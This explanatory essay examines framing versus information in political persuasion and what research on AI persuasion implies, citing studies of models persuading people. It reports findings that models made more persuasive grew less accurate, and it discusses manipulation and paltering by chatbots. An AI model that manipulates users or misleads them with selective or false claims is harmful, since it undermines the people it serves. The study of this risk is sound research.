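# Facts and Framing in AI Persuasion: Which Changes Minds, and What That Means for Safety

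## Framing, information and how attitude change is measured

Framing is the choice of which words to use for a fact and which sides of an issue to emphasize. Psychologists and political scientists have studied it for decades, and in many of their experiments, changing only the description shifted people's opinions. Since 2024, researchers have also run experiments in which people talk with large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and measured how far participants' political views move. In these experiments, the models persuaded best when researchers told them to argue with facts and evidence.

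The two groups of researchers did not always mean the same thing by a frame or a fact, and they often measured different things, so comparing their two results does not establish that facts persuade better than framing.

### Three ways to argue for one policy

Framing researchers have often used the example of a city council deciding whether to let a hate group hold a rally. An official who wants to allow the rally can argue for it in at least three ways.

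She could reword a fact. If 95 of the last 100 such rallies passed without injuries (an invented figure), she could say that, or she could say that five had injuries. Or she could leave the figures alone and talk about free speech, while her opponent talks about public safety. Or she could tell the council something it did not know, for instance that the police have a new plan to keep marchers and counter-protesters on separate streets.

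Rewording the injury figure is equivalency framing, which means describing logically identical facts in different words. James Druckman's *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (2001) gives the example of an economic programme that people may rate more favourably when told it will bring 95% employment than when told it will bring 5% unemployment. Talking up free speech is emphasis framing, which means stressing some considerations about an issue over others so that people give those considerations more weight.

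The official's statement about the police plan is informational content, meaning the factual claims in a message that could change what the audience believes. These claims can be false. If the police have no such plan, her statement still counts as informational content, and it may be just as persuasive to a council that trusts her.

Druckman separates the two kinds of framing because they reflect very differently on the people who respond to them. A competent citizen's preferences should not depend on arbitrary features of the question, a requirement that theorists call preference invariance. Someone who supports the programme when it is described in terms of 95% employment but opposes it when described in terms of 5% unemployment breaks that requirement, and leaves a government with no preference to act on. Someone who turns against the rally after hearing about public safety does not break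 it, because a different consideration has come into play and they may have decided that it matters more.

So one word covers something that looks like a mistake and something that looks like ordinary political argument.

### Attitudes as weighted sums

Framing researchers often write an attitude as a sum:

attitude = Σ (evaluation of each consideration × its weight)

A consideration is anything a person thinks is relevant to the issue. Its evaluation is how good or bad the policy looks in that respect, and its weight is how much the consideration counts, with all the weights adding up to 1. Emphasis framing changes the weights, while information changes the evaluations or adds a new consideration.

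Suppose a council member has two considerations about the rally. Allowing it looks good for free speech (+1) but bad for public safety (−1). If she weights them equally, at 0.5 each, her attitude is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and she is undecided. The official then makes a speech about free speech, which shifts her weights to 0.7 and 0.3. Her attitude becomes 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, although she has learned nothing new about the rally.

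If she starts with the same views but gets the police plan instead, it might reassure her enough to raise her evaluation of public safety from −1 to −0.2.

| What the council member hears | Free speech (evaluation × weight) | Public safety (evaluation × weight) | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | +1 × 0.5 | −1 × 0.5 | 0 |
| The free-speech frame | +1 × 0.7 | −1 × 0.3 | +0.4 |
| The police plan | +1 × 0.5 | −0.2 × 0.5 | +0.4 |
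| Both | +1 × 0.7 | −0.2 × 0.3 | +0.64 |

The frame and the fact leave her with the same attitude. An experimenter who measures only that attitude records +0.4 in both cases and cannot tell whether she changed what she believes about safety or how much it matters to her. To find out, the experimenter would have to ask her about each separately.

The frame and the fact each move her attitude by 0.4 alone, but the last row shows that together they move it by only 0.64, because good news about safety has less effect once she cares less about it. If the opponent had already raised her weight on safety to 0.7, her attitude would have started at −0.4, and the same police plan would have moved it by 0.56. A fact changes attitudes most when people already care about what it bears on, so a persuader who picks facts well achieves part of the effect of framing.

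New considerations make framing and information even harder to separate. Telling her that policing the rally will use up the budget for youth clubs gives her information, which adds a third item with a negative evaluation. But the weights must still add up to 1, so free speech and safety now count for less.

Equivalency framing fits the formula badly. The wording "five in a hundred ended in injuries" adds no new consideration and gives no reason to reweigh the old ones. Druckman reports psychological work suggesting that many such effects are automatic, with positive wording nudging people towards a positive judgement. In the model's terms, the person's evaluation changes even though they have learned nothing.

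The formula is better for keeping track of attitude change than for describing how people think. Researchers have disagreed about how the weights change. Some hold that a frame just makes a consideration easier to recall, and people use whatever comes to mind. Others hold that people think about whether the consideration deserves more weight. The experiments Druckman reviews support the second view, at least for emphasis framing.

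### How a persuasion experiment works

The largest published set of AI persuasion experiments follows the usual design. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, which together covered 707 political issues. Each participant was randomly assigned one issue and rated their attitude to it on a three-item scale from 0 to 100. Most then had a conversation of two to ten turns with a model instructed to argue for a particular stance, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. Everyone then completed the same scale again.

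The persuasive effect is the average attitude in the treated group after the conversation minus the average in the control group at the same point. Researchers assign participants to the groups at random, so with enough people the groups start out alike on average, in their politics and in everything else. People's answers also drift for other reasons, such as second thoughts or boredom, but this happens in both groups, so the subtraction removes it.

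The "before" rating is not strictly needed for this, but it adds precision. Most of the spread in final attitudes comes from where people began, so adjusting for the starting point removes a lot of noise. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) cites an earlier estimate that detecting a fairly small effect takes about 1,000 respondents with a single measurement, and between 200 and 600 when attitudes are also measured beforehand.

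Researchers have long worried that people who are asked the same question twice will stick to their first answer to seem consistent. Jordan and her colleagues reran six published political experiments on 13,163 American adults, varying whether they measured the outcome once or repeatedly, and found slightly smaller effects with repeated measurement. Measuring once is still the most common design in survey experiments, but Hackenburg and colleagues measured twice. If this difference affects comparisons between AI persuasion and older framing results at all, it makes AI look slightly less persuasive than it is.

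#### Points and standard deviations

Hackenburg and colleagues report an average persuasive effect of 9.4 percentage points across the conditions they tested. This means that the treated group's average was 9.4 points higher on the 100-point scale, not that 9.4% of people changed sides. Everyone might have moved a little, or a minority might have moved a lot. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, compares a shift of about ten points to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer, talking to the barman, and walking out lukewarm about beer but still preferring white wine.

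Many framing experiments ask people to choose between answers, such as allow or forbid, or programme A or programme B, instead of rating their attitude on a scale. In these experiments, a ten-point effect means ten more people in every hundred picked one answer. A person who moves from 30 to 40 on an attitude scale adds ten points to the calculation in a study that uses the scale, but she may add nothing in a study that asks for a choice, because she still opposes the policy.

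Other researchers report a standardised effect, usually written d:

d = (treated average − control average) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread. If it is 25 points, a ten-point effect is d = 0.4. If opinion is more polarised and the standard deviation is 40 points, the same effect is d = 0.25. A published d of 0.2 could therefore mean five points or eight. Without the standard deviation for that scale in that sample, nobody can convert between points and d, and a ranking that mixes the two is close to meaningless.

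Then there is the matter of what the control group got, which I suspect causes more confusion than the units.

Jordan and colleagues reran a foreign-aid experiment in which some respondents learned that aid takes up about 1% of the US federal budget and the rest received no information. In their experiment on genetically modified food, one group read favourably framed information and the "control" group read unfavourably framed information. If each frame moved people five points in its own direction, the experiment would show a ten-point effect, whereas comparing either frame with no information would show a five-point effect.

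#### Beliefs, attitudes and behaviour

A belief is something a person takes to be true, for example that rallies of this kind rarely end in injuries. An attitude is being for or against something, and behaviour is what the person does, such as signing a petition. Each can change without the others. A voter can learn and accept that foreign aid is 1% of the budget but still oppose it.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) measured opinion and behaviour separately in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. Their nine studies at Google DeepMind involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, and covered public policy, finance and health. Participants gave a 0–100 rating before and after talking to a model. They were then given two tasks with real consequences, one involving a commitment in principle and the other involving money. The researchers call the rating a belief,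 but on policy questions it records a stance, which political scientists would normally call an attitude.

The control group in these studies read information cards that favoured one side. The reported effects therefore measure what a conversation adds to one-sided reading, and they are not directly comparable with effects measured against no persuasion.

### Persuasion and manipulation

None of these measures distinguishes good influence from bad, because a ten-point shift counts the same whether the person weighed sound evidence or believed a fabricated claim.

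Simon defines persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as bypassing that process through deception. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, use "persuasion" to cover both. They distinguish rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, from manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. They concede that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice, since a fitness coach, for example, may cite proven health benefits and shame the client's body in the same session.

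Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Any attempt at manipulation does process harm, because it fails to respect the target's ability to think things through. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the change is against the target's interests. An attitude scale can detect some outcome harm but no process harm.

Manipulation is hard to define. The most popular idea is that it bypasses reason, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) describes problems with both strict and broad versions of this definition. The strict version covers subliminal advertising but excludes nagging and guilt trips, because the victim notices them. Extending the definition to any non-rational influence makes it too broad, since it would then include graphic smoking warnings and even dressing up for a job interview.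 *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) similarly objects that people often take someone's word for things without conscious reasoning, which hardly makes the speaker a manipulator. Other accounts define manipulation as trickery, which excludes nagging, or as pressure, which excludes lies that put no pressure on the listener.

Druckman faced a related problem in deciding when political elites manipulate citizens. If manipulation means leaving citizens with preferences different from those they would hold with the best available information, someone has to know what those preferences would be. He instead asked whether the influence works automatically or gives people a chance to think about it.

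Equivalency framing does worst on that test. A surgeon who knows that patients accept an operation more readily at "90% survival" than at "10% fatality" can use the wording to steer them, even though both numbers are true. Defenders point out that the surgeon has to say one or the other first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that bumping into people is unavoidable in a crowded subway car, but that doesn't excuse deliberately bumping a rival for a job out of the door. Emphasis framing is easier to defend if people do consider whether the emphasized point deserves the weight.

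Rational persuasion consists of giving people evidence, but factual claims can still mislead or cause harm. A false claim can look exactly like evidence to someone who cannot check it. True claims can also mislead if the speaker selects them to create a false impression, which is known as paltering. Even honest persuasion can cause harm when a relevant fact is missing. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone persuaded to feed a child a nutritious meal who had no way of knowing about the child's allergy.

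Still, accuracy has a great practical advantage, because a fact-checker can look up a claim, while there is no agreed test for whether a chatbot has bypassed someone's reason. If AI persuades mainly through factual claims, perhaps developers could hold models to true ones and be left with the benign sort of influence. Whether this would control the risk depends on whether the danger lies mainly in false claims or a model could do as much damage by choosing among true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. That finding gives the question some urgency but does not settle it, because the false claims could be causing the persuasion or merely accompanying it.

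## How large framing effects are and when they fade

In the most famous framing experiment, a change of wording alone shifted people's choices by 50 percentage points. Most framing effects are much smaller, and they shrink further under conditions common outside the laboratory, such as when people also hear the other side.

### The disease problem

In 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease outbreak expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% took the certain option.

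Another group chose between the same two programmes, described in terms of deaths. Under the certain option 400 people would die, while the gamble offered a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain option, although 400 deaths out of 600 is the same outcome as 200 people saved.

Tversky and Kahneman explained the switch with prospect theory, their account of how people choose under risk. People treat outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point, and the wording sets that starting point. Each further life gained or lost also matters a little less to them than the one before. A square root has this property, so it can stand in for the theory's actual curve:

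| Wording | Value of the certain option | Value of the gamble | Share choosing the certain option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | √200 ≈ 14.1 | ⅓ × √600 ≈ 8.2 | 72% |
| Lives lost | −√400 = −20 | −⅔ × √600 ≈ −16.3 | 22% |

The certain option is worth more when the programmes are described in terms of lives saved, but the gamble is less bad when they are described in terms of lives lost. This switch comes from the curve of the value function. Retellings often credit it to loss aversion, the idea that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases, but loss aversion would multiply both values in the bottom row by the same number, which cannot change their order.

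The effect has replicated at about half its original size. In the Many Labs project, Richard Klein and colleagues (2014) reran the problem in 36 samples totaling more than 6,000 people and found d = 0.60, compared with 1.13 in the original. If choices split roughly evenly overall, this means the two framings differ by about 29 percentage points instead of 50.

Alexander Steiger and Anton Kühberger (2018) reached a similar figure, d = 0.52, from older studies of risky choice, using a method that corrects for journals' preference for positive results. However, the method uses only the experiments that found a statistically significant effect, so the estimate describes only those. The average across all the studies in the same collection had been 0.31.

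Even at 29 points the effect is large, but the disease problem is a strange test of persuasion because people have no prior opinion about the two programmes and nobody argues for either. It also has no neutral version, so the experiment can't show whether talk of saving lives makes people more cautious, talk of deaths makes them more willing to take risks, or both.

### Framing real issues

Political scientists have done little research on rewording facts about actual problems. Sahn, Stoker and Lerman, in *Equivalency Framing of Problems and Policy Solutions*, cite a count of 372 political framing experiments published since 2000, of which only about 10% used equivalency framing. When they sorted those by type, only five described the same fact in positive or negative terms.

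So they ran their own experiments on a nationally representative sample of American adults. The texts covered high-school achievement, drinking water, marine pollution or access to hospital care. Some described a problem, giving either the percentage of people with a good outcome, such as safe water, or the percentage with a bad one. Others described a policy as either increasing the good outcomes or reducing the bad ones.

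Negative wording made people more worried and angrier about the problems, and they judged the problems more serious and more deserving of government attention. The effect on anger was especially large. But the wording of the policies did not change how many people supported them.

That makes it harder to extrapolate from the disease problem to politics. Telling people how many households have unsafe water may alarm them more than telling them how many have safe water, but they still have to decide whether a particular policy is any good. Sahn and colleagues list several possible reasons for the effects of negative wording. It may stir up negative feelings that affect people's judgement, or people may find bad news easier to believe. In one study they cite, people were much more willing to believe that police had failed to clear 30% of rape cases than that police had cleared 70% of them. Others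 argue that a speaker's choice of wording is itself information.

Emphasis framing has a much larger literature, and its standard example is a hate-group rally. In an experiment published in 1997, Thomas Nelson, Rosalee Clawson and Zoe Oxley showed students one of two local television news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally in Ohio. One report treated the rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. Students who watched the free-speech report were more willing to tolerate the Klan's activities. The researchers got the same result in a second experiment with a simulated online news service.

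They also checked how the frame worked. The reports changed how important people thought public order was, which is a weight in the weighted sum, but did not change how readily ideas about free speech or public order came to mind.

A survey question can have a similar effect with much less material. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault (2004) asked people whether a hate group should be allowed to hold a rally. 85% were in favour when the question stressed the importance of free speech, compared with 45% when it stressed the risk of violence. This 40-point gap is closer to Tversky and Kahneman's result than to any of the later averages, and it comes from the most favourable setting a frame could have, because the question raised only one consideration and people had to answer immediately.

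### What the averages show

A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, which guards against building a theory on the most striking examples. *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020), a meta-analysis of 138 experiments on political framing, found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour. The effects were small in experiments where people encountered competing frames.

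By convention, a d of about 0.5 is a medium effect and about 0.2 is a small one. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, these effects are shifts of about 12 and 5 points. So an unopposed frame can move political attitudes a fair amount, and a frame that meets some opposition moves them perhaps half as much or less.

The figure for competition calls for some caution because, in a meta-analysis, experiments with competing frames usually differ from those without them in other ways too, such as the issue or the kind of participants. Experiments that vary only competition are better evidence of its effect.

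The average may also be badly inflated, because journals prefer to publish positive results, and this alone can have a large effect. Suppose the true effect of a frame is d = 0.2 and researchers test it on two groups of 50 people. With groups this small, chance moves the result up or down by about 0.2 in a typical experiment, and only results above about 0.39 count as statistically significant. If journals publish only those results, every published effect will be about twice the true size or larger.

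Publication bias seems to have inflated the framing effects reported in research on moral judgements. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, that described the same moral choice in terms of either good outcomes or bad ones, such as lives saved or lives lost. When each participant saw only one version, the average effect was d = 0.50, which fell to 0.22 after correction for publication bias.

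That correction is also an estimate that depends on assumptions about which studies are missing. Still, the corrected effect is less than half the uncorrected one, which is a good reason not to rely on uncorrected averages elsewhere in this field.

The corrected figure also compares two opposite frames with each other, so each one may account for only about half of it, or d = 0.11. On a scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, that is under 3 points. The average conversation in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues moved people 9.4 points relative to an unpersuaded control group. This doesn't show that AI models are three times as persuasive as frames, because the frames were sentences about moral dilemmas and the conversations were about policy issues. Comparing the uncorrected 12.5 points with the 9.4 would suggest that frames are more persuasive, but that conclusion would be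 no better justified.

Metaphors are a more everyday kind of frame. Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019), in *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, pooled 91 results from 34,783 people. They searched dissertations and conference papers as well as journals to reduce the bias towards positive findings. They distinguished metaphorical words from metaphorical concepts. A writer who describes countries in the euro crisis as "under fire" and "losing ground" is using words from war. A writer can also use the concept alone, for example by covering an election as a race, reporting who is ahead and who is behind, without racing vocabulary.

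Both kinds of metaphorical frame influenced people's beliefs and attitudes more than non-metaphorical frames did, and the effects were larger when the metaphor shaped the whole account than when it only supplied the vocabulary. One plausible reason is that covering an election as a race changes what the article is about, so readers learn about polls instead of tax plans. That difference in content also makes it harder to attribute the effect to framing alone.

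### Opposing frames and conversations

The simplest way to weaken a frame is to present a competing one. For example, the council member's attitude went from 0 to +0.4 after a speech about free speech. If an equally good speech about safety then moves the weights back to 0.5 each, her attitude returns to 0.

When Sniderman and Theriault gave people both sides' frames, people became more likely to choose the policy that fitted their own values. Someone who cares a great deal about liberty ends up supporting the rally, while someone who cares a great deal about order ends up opposing it. The average may not move much in such a case, so an experimenter who saw only the average might conclude that neither frame had any effect.

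Some frames are stronger than others. In 2007, Dennis Chong and James Druckman published experiments on a proposal to limit urban growth and on an extremist group's rally. They first had people rate how effective various arguments were, then used the ratings to identify strong and weak frames for each side. For the growth proposal, preserving open space was a strong argument in favour, and the economic cost was a strong argument against. One weak argument was that voters might not be competent to decide the matter. Participants then read different combinations of these frames, with some frames repeated.

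Framing still influenced people when they saw competing frames, but a frame's strength mattered more than how often they saw it. Two strong frames on opposite sides tended to offset each other, while a strong frame could beat a weak one even when the weak one appeared more often. A weak frame shown against a strong one sometimes pushed people toward the opposing side, presumably because it looked feeble by comparison.

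The finding that strong frames persuade is somewhat circular, because a frame counts as strong if people in a pretest found it effective. The result about repetition is more useful because it doesn't follow from that definition. Neither finding explains what makes a frame strong, though part of the answer may be that it gives people a good reason to believe its claims.

People can encounter the opposing frame in ordinary conversation. In *Framing and Deliberation*, Druckman and Nelson (2003) gave people articles about campaign finance reform that stressed either free speech or the influence of special interests. Some participants then discussed the issue in small groups. Discussion eliminated the framing effect in groups that mixed people who had read different frames, but made no difference to it in groups where everyone had read the same frame.

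People who discussed the issue only with others who had seen the same frame were as influenced by it as people who had not talked to anyone. Discussion made a difference only when someone in the conversation could offer the other consideration. When the researchers contacted participants again about ten days later, the original framing effect had disappeared, even among those who had not heard the other side.

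Framing effects may also weaken without discussion, when a person considers the reasons for each option in a different order. According to query theory, people form a preference by asking themselves questions, such as why they might take the sure option and why they might gamble. The reasons they think of first make later ones harder to think of, and the wording of the choice affects which question they start with. Researchers can test this by having people list their reasons in a different order. *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (2025) found that changing the order cut the effect of a frame on choice from d = 0.92 to d = 0.39.

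The effect fell by more than half, although nobody offered an argument or a fact. This suggests that part of a frame's effect comes from people stopping their thinking too soon, and that prompting them to start from the other side is an easy defence. The remaining effect of 0.39 is still larger than McDonald and colleagues' corrected average, so the defence is only partial.

Framing effects also depend on whether the source is credible. In one experiment in Druckman's *On the Limits of Framing Effects*, people read about a Klan rally in an article attributed either to the *New York Times* or to the *National Enquirer*, a supermarket tabloid. The frame shifted opinions when the article was attributed to the *Times*, but not when it was attributed to the *Enquirer*. Both versions raised the same considerations, so this result is hard to reconcile with the view that people respond to whatever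 considerations a message brings to mind. Readers apparently judged whether the source was worth listening to before changing how much weight they gave each consideration.

### Earlier exposure and free choice

People also come to an experiment having already heard about the issue. Druckman and Leeper (2012), in *Learning More from Political Communication Experiments*, call this pretreatment and point out that most researchers ignore it. They studied it once by controlling what people saw before the main experiment and once by using an issue that had already received public attention.

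The weighted sum shows why earlier exposure matters. Suppose the news has spent a week presenting the rally as a free-speech issue, and the council member's weights have moved to 0.7 and 0.3. An experimenter then gives another free-speech article to half of a group of people like her, and it changes nothing. Both halves score +0.4, so the measured effect is zero, even though the frame moved everyone by 0.4 the week before.

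A null result can therefore mean either that a frame has no effect or that it had its effect before the test. A safety frame tested on the same people could look very powerful, because it would have 0.4 points of earlier influence to undo, or it could fail completely if they have settled on their view. Druckman and Leeper argue that some people shift with each new message while others hold dogmatically to the opinion they formed first.

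People in experiments usually read what the researcher gives them, while in ordinary life they can choose what to read. *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability* (Druckman, Fein and Leeper, 2012) tracked people's opinions on health care policy over time and let some participants choose which information to read. Having this choice did not weaken the effect of framing.

Earlier research with captive participants had found that opinions drifted back after a frame and that a later frame could replace an earlier one. Participants who could choose instead kept the opinion they had formed from the first frame and rejected later ones. The same pattern appeared when researchers repeated the early frame several times. Druckman and colleagues think the reason is biased searching, in which people look for material that suits the view they already have.

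This seems to conflict with Chong and Druckman's finding that repetition matters little. But their participants saw all the frames together and could compare them, so repeating a weak argument did not make it look better next to a strong one. When people see the frames weeks apart, repeating the early one gives them time to settle on a view before they see its rival. Freedom to choose weakens whichever frame comes late and can make the first one very hard to shift.

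### What this suggests about chatbots

None of these experiments involved a chatbot, so what they imply for AI persuasion is inference.

Someone talking to a model can reply to its framing, unlike someone reading an article. If a model says that a rally is about free speech and the person replies that people might get hurt, the person has introduced the opposing frame. By analogy with the mixed discussion groups, framing should then have much less effect. The effect should shrink most on familiar issues, where users have already heard the main arguments and can use them to object.

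On an obscure issue the user may have no objections. The exchange then looks more like a discussion among people who all read the same article, and that kind of discussion did not weaken the frame. The user can ask questions, but this protects only someone who knows what to ask about. The user may ask about free speech because the model has been talking about it. If free choice works here as it did with health care, the user's own questions could make the first frame last.

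The analogy with discussion groups is also too optimistic in one respect, because a persuasive model is instructed to win, as the people in those groups were not, and it can answer objections for as long as the user keeps raising them. Chong and Druckman's results suggest that the model would gain little by repeating its frame, but it could drop a weak argument and try a stronger one, which an article cannot do. How much this would sway users depends partly on whether they see the model as a credible source, like the *Times*, or a dubious one, like the *Enquirer*.

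Objections may also change the kind of persuasion that works. Once the user has said that people might get hurt, going on about free speech looks evasive. A better reply is a factual claim, such as that the police have a plan to keep the two sides apart, or that earlier rallies of this kind mostly passed without injuries. Conversation may therefore push any competent persuader away from emphasis and towards information, because users ask about what the frame left out. Researchers could test this by giving the same frame to some people as a fixed text and to others through a model that is allowed to stress it but not to add facts. If the inference is right, the frame should persuade less in conversation, and the gap should be widest among people who already know the other side's case.

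## Why framing experiments often change the information too

In most framing experiments, the frame is a speech, a news report or a short argument, and these tend to contain facts. Suppose one group reads that a rally is about free speech, while another reads that it threatens public order and that the last such rally ended in a brawl. If the second group is less tolerant of the rally, the reason could be the emphasis on order, the news about the brawl, or both.

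The usual definition of emphasis framing allows the facts to differ between frames. *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, an entry in a 2025 encyclopedia of political communication, notes that emphasis frames, unlike equivalency frames, do not present logically equivalent information. When the facts do differ, the effect researchers measure may be partly due to the information.

### One argument, sentence by sentence

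Hopkins and Mummolo (2017) discuss this problem in *Assessing the Breadth of Framing Effects*, and their own materials illustrate it. In December 2011 they showed American adults short arguments from an unnamed US senator. They intended one of these, a seven-sentence attack on the government's 2009 economic stimulus package, to frame the issue as a matter of distrust in government.

| Sentence, in brief | What it gives the reader |
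|---|---|
| More than 10 million Americans are out of work, and recovery will take years | A figure and a forecast |
| Washington made things worse with an $800 billion package, over $2,500 per person | Two figures and a claim that the package did harm |
| Much of the money seems not to have helped | A claim that the policy failed |
| Unemployment is still very high | A fact, as evidence of the failure |
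| The money went to pork-barrel projects and bureaucrats instead of jobs | A claim about where the money went |
| Washington can't balance its own budget | A familiar fact that makes competence seem relevant |
| How can we trust it with so much taxpayer money? | No factual claim, only a reason to judge the package by trust |

Only the last sentence is pure emphasis, though the one before it comes close. The other five could change what someone believes about the economy or the package, depending on what that person already knows. Someone who already knows about the pork-barrel projects, for example, learns nothing from the fifth sentence. Hopkins and Mummolo chose prominent issues partly for this reason. They wrote their argument about terrorism to sound familiar, so that it would mostly change how people used considerations they already had.

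The table below shows how much each argument changed support for the senator's side of the same issue, compared with a control group that read nothing. The last column gives this effect in control-group standard deviations.

| Argument | Readers who found it convincing | Effect (points out of 100) | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus package | 66.7% | 5.48 | 0.17 |
| Terrorism | 59.7% | 3.99 | 0.16 |
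| Health care | 66.9% | 2.22 | 0.08 |
| Crime | 51.3% | 1.68 | 0.08 |

The facts may explain the result in the top row. The health care argument ends with almost the same two sentences about the budget and trust, and readers found it just as convincing, but it moved opinion less than half as far. Its figures describe the size of the health system and aren't evidence that the government runs things badly.

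I don't think we can conclude much from this comparison. The standard errors are 1.4 and 1.2 points, so the gap between the two arguments could be due to chance, and Hopkins and Mummolo suggest that party loyalties make opinions on health care hard to shift. Measured in standard deviations, the terrorism argument was also about as effective as the stimulus argument, although it contains no statistics.

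### How far the effects spread

Hopkins and Mummolo mainly studied whether a frame on one issue changes opinions on others. They asked 3,318 respondents about federal spending on crime, terrorism, health care, economic stimulus and aid to the poor. Most effects were limited to the issue the argument addressed or a closely related one. The terrorism argument had no detectable effect on opinions about the other four areas. The crime argument raised support for anti-terrorism spending by about 3 points, and the health care argument raised opposition to stimulus spending by 2.7 points.

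They took these narrow effects as a sign of framing, reasoning that an argument that worked by stirring up party loyalty would have moved opinions on many issues at once. But information has narrow effects too. *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby) tested five opinion pieces. They moved readers by about half a point on a 7-point scale on the issue they covered, and hardly at all on other issues. *Updating in Parallel under Threat* (Georgarakis, 2021) tested eleven treatments, including factual information and frames, on 9,110 Americans. The treatments generally didn't change opinions on unrelated policies, except when they were emotionally strong. Narrow effects are therefore evidence against party loyalty as the explanation, but they don't show whether framing or information changed people's opinions.

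One result in Hopkins and Mummolo's data is a little more informative. Their stimulus argument ends with an appeal to distrust that applies equally well to health care, and they used it again in their health care argument. If that appeal accounted for most of the stimulus argument's effect, the argument should also have reduced support for health spending. Its effect there was under one point and indistinguishable from zero, as one would expect if people were persuaded by the claims about wasted stimulus money. However, opinions on health spending were hard for any argument to change, and the health care argument did affect opinions on the stimulus.

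### What counts as a framing effect

Hopkins and Mummolo cite several critics who warned that common research designs cannot separate framing from persuasion or information. They include Dietram Scheufele and Shanto Iyengar, who called for new directions in framing research in 2012, and Thomas Leeper and Rune Slothuus, who wrote the 2015 working paper *Can Citizens Be Framed? How Information, Not Emphasis, Changes Opinions*.

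If Leeper and Slothuus are right, much of the apparent effect of frames comes from the facts they contain. Even a very short frame can contain a fact. Sniderman and Theriault's survey question stressed the risk of violence at a hate-group rally, and some respondents may have learned from it that there was such a risk.

In 2001, Thomas Nelson and Elaine Willey proposed reserving the word "framing" for messages that reorganize what people already know, and treating messages that supply new information as ordinary persuasion.

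Slothuus (2008), in *More Than Weighting Cognitive Importance*, objected that Nelson and Willey's definition confuses a message with its effects. Two people may watch the same news report presenting a Klan rally as a threat to public order. One has thought about disorder at rallies before and now gives it more weight, while the other has never thought about it and gains a new consideration. Under the definition, the report would frame the issue only for the first viewer. Slothuus preferred to call the report a frame in both cases and use experiments to find out how it works.

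### Two stories about welfare

He tested this on Danish students in 2004, using a real government proposal to cut welfare benefits after six months. One group read a newspaper story about getting people into jobs, another read one about the cuts creating poverty, and a control group read about international terrorism.

Slothuus took unusual care to keep the facts the same. Both stories described the proposal in identical terms, including how much a family could lose each month, and both cited ministry figures indicating that people on welfare gained little by taking a job. Each also mentioned the other side's main argument. The stories differed in their headlines, openings and quotations.

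But the quotations also contained factual claims. In the jobs story, the employment minister said that some people flatly refuse to take a job. In the poverty story, the leader of an association of social service managers said that most recipients are motivated but lack the qualifications employers want. These are rival claims about why people are on welfare, and each group read only one.

On a scale from 0 to 1, average support for the proposal was 0.55 after the jobs story, 0.36 after the poverty story and 0.44 in the control group. The stories also changed both parts of the weighted sum. Readers of the jobs story rated work incentives as more important than readers of the poverty story did (0.78 versus 0.70), which is a difference in weight. They also agreed more with explanations that blamed recipients for being on welfare (0.46 versus 0.39), which is a difference in belief.

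Slothuus calls this a dual-process model because a frame can change opinions by changing the importance people give to considerations, the content of those considerations, or both. When he took his measures of importance and belief into account, the gap in support between the two stories shrank from 0.19 to 0.11.

The processes also seemed to depend on how much people knew about politics. Among moderately knowledgeable students, both importance and belief helped explain the effect. Among the most knowledgeable, only importance did, perhaps because they had heard the arguments before or were better at resisting them. Slothuus reports no framing effect among the least knowledgeable, but their estimated effect of 0.11 was not far below the 0.16 among the most knowledgeable. With only 49 people, the group may have been too small for the study to detect an effect.

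The share of the effect that went through each process is much less certain. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, a book draft about how information changes political opinions, Coppock (2019) explains why Slothuus's method, the standard one for estimating such shares, is prone to bias. The experimenter assigns the stories at random but not the beliefs people hold after reading them. Something nobody measured, such as resentment of people on welfare, might make a student both blame recipients and support the cuts. Blaming recipients would then appear to cause the support even if it did not. People may also decide they like the proposal first and then find reasons to blame recipients.

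Random assignment gives good evidence that the stories affected both what people considered important and what they believed, but the evidence for how much each contributed to their change in opinion is much weaker.

### A glass that is half empty

Returning to equivalency framing, where the stated facts are identical by definition, may not solve the problem, because different wordings of the same facts can still give people different information. The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie call this information leakage. They argue that speakers don't choose their words at random, so the choice can reveal something about the situation, especially the reference point the speaker has in mind.

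Suppose someone in another room says that a glass is half empty. The listener knows how much water it holds but not whether it started full or empty, and considers both equally likely. Suppose also that 80% of speakers would say "half empty" if the glass had started full, but only 30% would if it had started empty. (These numbers are invented.) By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

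P(started full | "half empty") = (0.8 × 0.5) ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 0.73

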